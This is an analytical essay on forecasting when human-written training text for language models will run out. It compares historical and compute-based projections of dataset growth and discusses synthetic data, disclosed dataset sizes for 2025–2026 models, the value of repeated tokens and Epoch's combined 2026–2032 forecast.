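Developers increasingly train language models partly on text written by other models. Arcee reports that more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens for its Trinity Large model were synthetic, including 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text.

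Nvidia describes a mixture of this kind in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model it trained on 20 trillion text tokens in two phases. Web data made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or 9.3 trillion in total. Some of this web data is synthetic, so human-written web text accounts for less than 9.3 trillion tokens, which is under half of the mixture. The rest includes PDFs, code, mathematics, academic papers and synthetic questions and answers.

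Some of the synthetic data is rewritten from text that the developer already had. For example, Nvidia extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and used an Alibaba model to turn each one into a question. By contrast, Nvidia added 173 billion tokens of new source code from GitHub, less than 1% of the 20 trillion tokens.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models released in November, lists 21.6 terabytes of published training data. Web and question-answering text makes up 5.3 terabytes, or about a quarter. The rest is mainly reasoning, planning, code tasks, mathematical solutions and rewritten text. File sizes only roughly indicate token counts, and a developer may use some files more heavily than others, but public web text is clearly a minority of this collection.

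Counting synthetic tokens as human text overstates demand for human text, and the error grows if the synthetic share is rising. If total dataset size grows by a factor of 2.4 a year while the human share falls from 100% to 50% over two years, the amount of human text used grows by a factor of only 1.7 a year. Once the share is stable, the two grow at the same rate again, and human text runs out about nine months later than it would have if the share had stayed at 100%.

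Rewritten web pages are harder to classify because they need no additional human text but let a developer do more useful training on the same pages, much as repetition does. A forecaster who excludes them from demand should also check that the estimate of the stock doesn't already include this benefit in its allowance for repetition.

### Disclosed datasets in 2025 and 2026

Despite these problems, the developers' own figures are the best available test of the 2024 trend. The last column of this table starts from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and grows 2.4-fold each year.

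| Date | Model | Tokens | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | 22 trillion |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 30 trillion, with images | 36 trillion |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| August 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 23 trillion | 47 trillion |
| April 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super | 25 trillion | 86 trillion |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 86 trillion |
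| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | 100 trillion |
| August 2026 | Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 120 trillion |

The trend worked very well until April 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3 landed almost exactly on it, a year after Llama 3. None of the 2026 models in the table has a larger dataset than Qwen3, and by April 2026 the trend predicted more than twice DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens. Growth at the lower end of the 2024 interval would have led to 52 trillion, or about 35 trillion from the paper's own starting point of 10 trillion, so DeepSeek's dataset is close to the bottom of the published range.

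Two Nvidia models show that larger models aren't always trained on more text. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion training tokens for a model with 12 billion active parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra, released two months later, has 55 billion active parameters but was trained on 20 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens and seems to have repeated its collection as a whole very little, since *DeepSeek-V4* describes a collection of more than 32 trillion. DeepSeek removed automatically generated and templated web pages from it. The collection also includes code and mathematics, so public human prose is only part of the total.

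### Slower growth or less disclosure

The developers with the largest training runs do not publish their dataset sizes. Epoch's table has no entry for any Claude or Gemini model, and its only recent OpenAI entries are the estimate for GPT-4 and the two gpt-oss figures. By the 6ND rule, training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴. The New York Times figures for GPT-6 Astra are about 100 times as high.

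Demand here means the size of the largest dataset, so Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are only a lower limit. An undisclosed dataset could be several times as large. If the historical trend continues, the largest dataset will have about 150 trillion tokens in December 2026. A dense model trained on that many tokens with 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute would have an overtraining factor of 6.8, within the range of 2 to 10 that seemed reasonable for the largest runs. A sparse model could use the same number of tokens with less overtraining. The trend could therefore still hold among the leading closed developers, though no public evidence shows that it does.

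Comparing successive models from the same developer removes some of the effect of changing disclosure:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2, 2 trillion (July 2023) | Llama 4, 30 trillion (April 2025) | 4.8× |
| Alibaba | Qwen-72B, 3 trillion (November 2023) | Qwen3, 36 trillion (April 2025) | 5.8× |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, 9 trillion (June 2024) | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 20 trillion (June 2026) | 1.5× |
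| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 33 trillion (April 2026) | 1.8× |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4.5, 23 trillion (August 2025) | GLM-5, 28.5 trillion (February 2026) | 1.5× |

Datasets grew around fivefold a year in the comparisons that end in April 2025, and less than twofold in the later ones. Five developers are a small sample, the periods differ, and Meta's figure includes images. Meta and Alibaba also started from small datasets and were catching up, so their earlier pace could not have lasted. Even so, growth among open developers has probably slowed, because all three later series grew more slowly than the 2024 estimate of 2.4 times a year, and missing disclosures can't explain that.

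The reason matters for a forecast. These developers may have less compute to spare for pretraining. Nvidia used less than half as much compute for Nemotron 3 Ultra as for Nemotron-4 340B, according to Epoch's figure for the older model. If compute is the limit, their demand for training tokens has slowed.

The other possibility is that good text is already getting scarce. A developer that wants 80 trillion tokens but can find only 30 trillion worth using will report 30 trillion, and in a regression the shortage will look like slower growth in demand. Heavy use of synthetic data is consistent with scarcity, but developers also generate text because it works well for training particular skills. In Nvidia's tests, adding synthetic legal data raised a smaller model's average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7.

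A historical projection can't separate these causes because it uses only the amount of data that developers trained on. It works best while text is plentiful. As the largest datasets approach the total stock of available text, their sizes increasingly reflect limited supply, so extending the trend will tend to underestimate how much text developers would use if they could get it.

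## Why the two methods give different exhaustion dates

Both methods end in the same calculation. Each supplies a current dataset size and a yearly growth factor, and the forecaster works out when the dataset will be as large as the stock of text. If the stock is S, the current dataset size is D₀ and the growth factor is g, this happens after t years, where D₀ × g^t = S. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

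years left = log(S/D₀) / log(g)

The historical projection starts at 10 trillion tokens and grows 2.4-fold a year, reaching 300 trillion after 1.477/0.380, or 3.9 years. The compute-based projection starts at 13 trillion tokens, a figure derived from Gemini Ultra's estimated compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, tokens double each year and reach 300 trillion after 1.363/0.301, or 4.5 years. Counting from the start of 2024, the historical projection reaches 300 trillion in late 2027 and the compute-based projection in mid-2028.

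The dates are much further apart with other published growth rates. At Epoch's current figure for language datasets, 3.7-fold a year, the historical projection reaches 300 trillion tokens in 2.6 years, in August 2026. If the compute of the largest runs grows only as fast as sales of AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put at 2.5-fold a year in October 2026, tokens grow 1.58-fold a year. The compute-based projection then takes 6.9 years and ends in late 2030.

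The formula treats the stock as fixed, but people keep writing. If the stock grows by a factor s each year, the denominator becomes log(g) − log(s). In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the total stock of online text was growing by about 7% a year and the high-quality part by 4 to 5%. Growth of 7% delays the historical date by four months and the compute-based date by six. If tokens grow only 1.58-fold a year, the delay is more than a year, because the stock has more time to grow before demand catches up. A stock of 300 trillion tokens growing by 7% a year would reach about 390 trillion in four years. That may explain why stock and demand meet near 400 trillion tokens in the 2024 projection.

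### Starting point and growth rate

The two methods give different exhaustion dates mainly because they assume different growth rates. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, a dataset that grows 2.4-fold a year, as in the historical projection, would take 3.9 years to exhaust the stock, while one that doubles every year, as in the compute-based projection, would take 4.9. The compute-based projection starts higher, at 13 trillion tokens, which brings its date forward by about four and a half months and narrows the gap to about eight months. Its datasets are larger than those in the historical projection until mid-2025 and smaller afterwards.

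The gap disappears if compute grows slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024), a dashboard from the same month as the 2024 forecast, reported that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, tokens grow 2.24-fold a year and rise from 13 trillion to 300 trillion in 3.9 years, the same as in the historical projection. So for a stock of this size, uncertainty about recent compute growth could account for the whole disagreement between the methods.

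### A rising ratio of tokens to parameters

The methods also make different assumptions about the tokens-per-parameter ratio. The compute-based projection fixes it at 20. The historical projection doesn't set it explicitly, but it extrapolates from past dataset growth, which reflects any changes in the ratio during those years.

By the 6ND rule, a model trained at a ratio of r tokens per parameter has D = √(rC/6). Dividing one year's value by the previous year's cancels the 6 and leaves a relation between growth factors:

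g_D = √(g_C × g_ratio)

Here g_D, g_C and g_ratio are the yearly growth of the dataset, training compute and tokens per parameter, respectively. For a sparse model, the ratio has to use active parameters.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With tokens per active parameter growing 3.1-fold a year, the formula gives token growth of √(5 × 3.1), or 3.9-fold a year, close to the 3.7-fold that Epoch AI reports for language datasets. With a constant ratio, the same compute growth would give only 2.2-fold. This suggests that datasets have grown both because compute increased and because the ratio rose.

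The close match is partly luck, because the three rates come from different samples. The compute figure comes from the largest language models since 2020, the ratio from open-weight models since 2022, and the 3.7 figure from a list that goes back to 2010 and includes many small academic models. The relation is guaranteed to hold exactly only when all three rates describe the same training runs and D counts every token processed.

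Pairs of individual models avoid this problem. The growth factors below are yearly averages, calculated from published parameter and token counts.

| Models compared | Compute | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.2× | 2.1× | 2.6× |
| Chinchilla (March 2022) to Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1.6× | 2.6× | 2.1× |

From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, compute accounts for about 60% of the growth in training tokens on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from the increase in tokens per parameter, from fewer than 2 to 39, and much of that was a one-time correction after the Chinchilla results. From Chinchilla to Kimi K2, the increase in tokens per active parameter accounts for about two thirds of the growth. That increase reflects sparsity, since Kimi K2 has fewer tokens per total parameter than Chinchilla. Neither the correction nor sparsity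 can raise the ratio of tokens to parameters indefinitely.

We can also use the relation to check what a historical projection implies about future models. Suppose compute starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and quadruples every year. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, the largest model would have about 50 tokens per active parameter when its dataset reaches 300 trillion tokens, and 107 in 2030. Both ratios are plausible, especially for a sparse model. If datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, the ratio would be about 290 at 300 trillion tokens and around 19,000 in 2030. A developer with that much compute would do far better with a larger model, so the higher rate cannot last until 2030.

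The date from the 3.7-fold projection has also passed, and the largest dataset in the earlier comparison is still Qwen3's, with 36 trillion tokens. A closed developer could have secretly trained a model on 300 trillion, but with GPT-6 Astra's reported 10²⁷ FLOP, that training run would have used 540 tokens per active parameter. Such a ratio is possible, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is 670, but that model took about a hundredth of the compute.

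### The slowdown in compute

A historical projection keeps growing at the same rate, while a compute-based projection slows down if the compute forecast does. In the 2024 paper's forecast, compute grows only about 1.4-fold a year once spending reaches the cap of 1% of world product. Tokens then grow 1.18-fold a year and take about four years to double, compared with nine and a half months in the historical projection.

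That figure is based on chips improving by 35% a year, but according to Epoch AI, their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If world product grew by 3% a year and spending stayed a constant share of it, compute would still grow 1.5-fold a year, and tokens would take a little over three years to double.

A limit on the length of training runs would have a much smaller effect. If runs stopped getting longer in mid-2027, compute growth would fall from 4-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The dataset would have about 147 trillion tokens by then and would reach 300 trillion in late 2028, about four months later than without the limit. The delay would be short because most of the growth needed to reach 300 trillion would have happened before mid-2027.

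### Larger stocks and wider gaps

Because the historical curve is steeper, the two methods move apart as the target rises. With the 2024 inputs, a stock ten times as large takes the historical projection 2.6 more years to reach and the compute-based projection 3.3. In the last column of this table, compute growth falls from 4-fold to 1.4-fold at the start of 2030:

| Stock (tokens) | Historical | Compute-based, steady growth | Compute-based, slowing from 2030 |
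|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | mid-2026 | late 2026 | late 2026 |
| 300 trillion | late 2027 | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | early 2029 | early 2030 | early 2031 |
| 3,000 trillion | mid-2030 | late 2031 | mid-2037 |

The gap is about four months for 100 trillion tokens. For 3,000 trillion, it is 16 months with steady growth and seven years with the slowdown. Nearly all of that seven-year gap depends on when the slowdown starts. If spending on a single run stays below the cap until 2034, as recent cost growth suggests, the steady-growth column applies to every row.

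The first version of the paper shows the same pattern. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues published the two methods' dates side by side for three kinds of data. These are the medians and 90% intervals, in decimal years:

| Stock | Historical | Compute-based |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality language | 2024.5 (2023.6–2025.8) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Low-quality language | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |
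| Images | 2046 (2037–2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032.0–2049.8) |

The largest dataset at the time had about 2 trillion words. The high-quality stock, estimated at 9 trillion, was only 4.5 times as large, so both methods projected that datasets would reach it within two years, and their dates were less than five months apart. The low-quality stock had a median estimate of 741 trillion words, about 370 times the largest dataset, and the projected dates for reaching it were eight years apart. By then, many of the simulated compute paths had reached limits on spending, while the historical trend continued to grow at more than 50% a year.

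For high-quality text, the compute-based date was slightly earlier, probably because that projection started a little higher. Google's PaLM, the largest training run in Epoch's data up to the end of 2022, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough compute for 2.9 trillion tokens, or about 2.2 trillion words, at the Chinchilla ratio. Google trained PaLM on far less text, as was usual before Chinchilla.

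The compute-based method gives later dates than the historical method for text because the rising ratio made past datasets grow faster than compute alone would have. For images, its date was seven years earlier because the largest datasets had taken three and a half years to double, growing more slowly than the square root of projected compute grows.

The simple formula does not reproduce the 2022 medians exactly. With a stock of 9 trillion words, a starting point of 2 trillion and the paper's doubling time of 15.8 months, it gives late 2025 instead of mid-2024. The published dates come from simulations over wide ranges of stocks and growth rates, and the median of such a simulation can differ from the result of a calculation that uses only central values.

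In the 2024 version, the two curves roughly match until about 2030, when the compute-based one begins to slow. For 2030, the historical projection gives 1,900 trillion tokens, while the compute-based one gives 830 trillion if compute grows fourfold a year and 1,600 trillion if it grows fivefold. Both reach the stock of 300 trillion tokens before 2030, so the later slowdown has little effect on the median date, though it would matter if the stock were much larger.

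### From the raw stock to 300 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues set the target by adjusting the amount of text on the web in two ways. They assume that quality filters keep between 10% and 40% of it, because much of the web consists of spam, menus and machine-generated pages. They then raise the total to allow for training on the same text several times.

In 2022, Epoch AI expected good training data to be about half web text and half books, papers and other curated sources, which limited the high-quality stock to roughly 10 trillion tokens. It attributes a fivefold increase since then to the finding that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated text, and another two- to fivefold increase to repetition. Together, these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, near the 2024 median of 300 trillion.

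A stock 30 times as large delays exhaustion by 3.9 years if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year and by 4.9 years if they double. The larger stock alone could explain the move in the exhaustion date from 2024 to 2028, with no change in the forecast of demand.

The quality filter remains a major uncertainty. Keeping 40% of the text instead of 10% makes the stock four times as large and delays the exhaustion date by 1.6 years in the historical projection and 2 years in the compute-based one. The right share to keep depends on the size of the training run, because larger runs can use lower-quality text.

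### What repeated text is worth

The credit given for repeated text is based on experiments by Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and their co-authors (2025), first published in 2023. They did 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. They varied the number of distinct tokens at a given compute budget to compare training on repeated text with training on fresh text. Up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

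They describe this with a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, the equivalent is

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R* is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repeated data loses its value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at about 15. Substituting D′ for D in the Chinchilla loss formula gives the predicted loss. A similar correction reduces the value of parameters when a model is too large for its data.

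| Passes | Equivalent fresh text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 × U | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 × U | 65% |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 × U | 8% |

With unlimited passes, training on repeated text approaches the value of training on 16 times as much distinct text. These experiments could justify a multiplier from 3 to 15, depending on how many passes a developer is willing to run. Villalobos and colleagues capped it at 5, which avoids relying on later passes that take as much compute as the first but add little.

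By the formula, 60 trillion distinct tokens become equivalent to five times as many fresh tokens, or 300 trillion, after about 5.7 passes. Those passes process 339 trillion tokens, which takes 13% more compute than training a model of the same size on 300 trillion fresh tokens.

Newer evidence suggests the cap is too high for large models. Lovelace and colleagues found that the older formula predicts too low a loss when models make many passes, and that its error grows with model size. The formula allows for repetition that stops helping but not for repetition that does harm, whereas in their data each additional pass does more damage than the one before. Their own formula also fits Muennighoff's published runs better, including those with up to 64 passes. In the three tests where they trained the recommended models, their formula gave three to five passes, fewer than the 5.7 needed for the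 full credit.

The penalty for repeating tokens rises with the number of parameters per distinct token, so a single credit cannot be right for every training run. The penalty also depends on training settings. Lovelace and colleagues reduced it by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters small during training.

If each distinct token counted three times instead of five, 60 trillion tokens would count as 180 trillion. The historical exhaustion date would then be seven months earlier, and the compute-based date nine months earlier.

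*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea of fresh-text equivalents by proposing a separate function for each strategy that assigns each reused or derived token a value in fresh tokens. It distinguishes training limited by compute, by data and by model size. If tokens are valued this way, the effective stock depends on how developers reuse the text and cannot be a single number fixed in advance.

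### Distinct tokens and processed tokens

The demand projections and the stock estimate treat repeated text differently. The effective stock is adjusted upward because models can train on the same text more than once, but the historical data are meant to count only distinct text. The compute-based projection counts every token processed, including repeats, so it is closer to how the stock is defined.

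The mismatch doesn't matter while developers train on each token only once. But the 300 trillion figure includes a twofold to fivefold increase for repetition, so only 60 to 150 trillion of those tokens are distinct. With 60 trillion distinct tokens, fresh text runs out at the start of 2026 under the historical projection and about two months later under the compute-based one. With 150 trillion, it runs out in early 2027 and mid-2027, respectively. To stay on either curve after that, developers would have to repeat text until they reached 300 trillion tokens. The exhaustion date for the effective stock therefore marks the end of useful repetition, one to two years after fresh text runs out.

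The size of the shortage also depends on how it is defined. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* estimates that the next generation of models will need 100 times the compute and 10 times the data, so available text will cover only about 10% of what they need. The tenfold increase follows from the square-root rule, but the 10% figure assumes that today's largest runs already need all the available text. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of Epoch's effective stock. A run with 100 times that compute would need 580 trillion tokens, and the stock would cover about half of them.

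### Combining the two projections

Epoch gives the historical and compute-based projections equal weight, which in a simulation amounts to drawing half of the possible futures from each. The probability that the largest dataset has reached the stock by a given year is therefore the average of the two methods' probabilities.

The case for combining the two methods is that they have different weaknesses. The historical projection ignores limits on compute. The compute-based projection would be wrong if compute grew more slowly than expected or the scaling laws failed, and Villalobos and colleagues warned of both possibilities in 2022. Combining the methods keeps an error in either one from determining the whole forecast, and weighting them equally avoids assuming that one is better.

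When the two distributions overlap heavily, as they do for 300 trillion tokens, the weights given to the two projections hardly affect the combined median. For the low-quality stock in the 2022 paper, they would have mattered a great deal. If each side of the published intervals follows a bell curve, weighting the two projections equally gives a median of about 2037. This median falls between two conflicting forecasts, since the historical projection gives a probability of about 85% that datasets will have reached the stock by that year, and the compute-based projection gives about 15%. The median moves to 2034 if the historical projection gets three quarters of the weight, and to 2039 if the compute-based projection does.

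Mixing the two projections does not reduce errors they share. Both use the same estimate of the data stock, so if that estimate is three times too high, both dates are too late. New evidence that compute growth is slowing should directly affect only the compute-based projection, but a reader who sees only the combined interval of 2026 to 2032 cannot make that adjustment.

The mixture also obscures the effect of overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues say their main forecast assumes compute-optimal training, but this is strictly true only of the compute-based half. The historical half extends growth that came partly from a rising ratio of tokens to parameters, so adding overtraining to both halves would count some of that rise twice.

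News coverage mostly presented the combined result. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, reported for the Associated Press that companies would exhaust the public supply around the turn of the decade, with "as early as 2026" in the headline. The single range combines different futures, since its early end requires fast dataset growth or a small stock, and its late end requires slow growth or a large stock.

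### Dates by method and assumption

All the dates below except Epoch's published forecast come from the formula with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens. One row uses the threefold yearly growth that Our World in Data gives for language datasets since 2010. The compute-based rows assume that models follow the Chinchilla ratio and that all training compute goes to pretraining.

The last four calculated rows start from 2026 figures. For the historical method, the starting point is Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, taken as the dataset size in December 2026. This probably makes the dates too late, since closed developers may have larger datasets. For the compute-based method, the starting point is the 58 trillion tokens that correspond to GPT-6 Astra's reported 10²⁷ FLOP. If growth continues at the 2024 rates, the two methods then give dates within a few months of each other, around early 2029. Nesov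 projects a shortage starting in 2027, but assumes sparse models, a higher ratio and a smaller stock that includes other kinds of data.

| Method | Starting point | Yearly growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 10 trillion, start of 2024 | tokens 3.7× | August 2026 |
| Historical | 10 trillion, start of 2024 | tokens 3× | early 2027 |
| Historical | 10 trillion, start of 2024 | tokens 2.4× | late 2027 |
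| Historical | 10 trillion, start of 2024 | tokens 1.9× (low end of the 2024 interval) | mid-2029 |
| Compute-based | 13 trillion, start of 2024 | compute 5× | late 2027 |
| Compute-based | 13 trillion, start of 2024 | compute 4× | mid-2028 |
| Compute-based | 13 trillion, start of 2024 | compute 3× | late 2029 |
| Compute-based | 13 trillion, start of 2024 | compute 2.5× | late 2030 |
| Historical, restarted | 36 trillion, December 2026 | tokens 2.4× | spring 2029 |
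| Historical, restarted | 36 trillion, December 2026 | tokens 1.8× (DeepSeek's recent pace) | mid-2030 |
| Compute-based, restarted | 58 trillion, autumn 2026 | compute 4× | early 2029 |
| Compute-based, restarted | 58 trillion, autumn 2026 | compute 2.5× | spring 2030 |
| Epoch's equal-weight mixture (2024) | both | both | 2028 (80% interval 2026–2032) |
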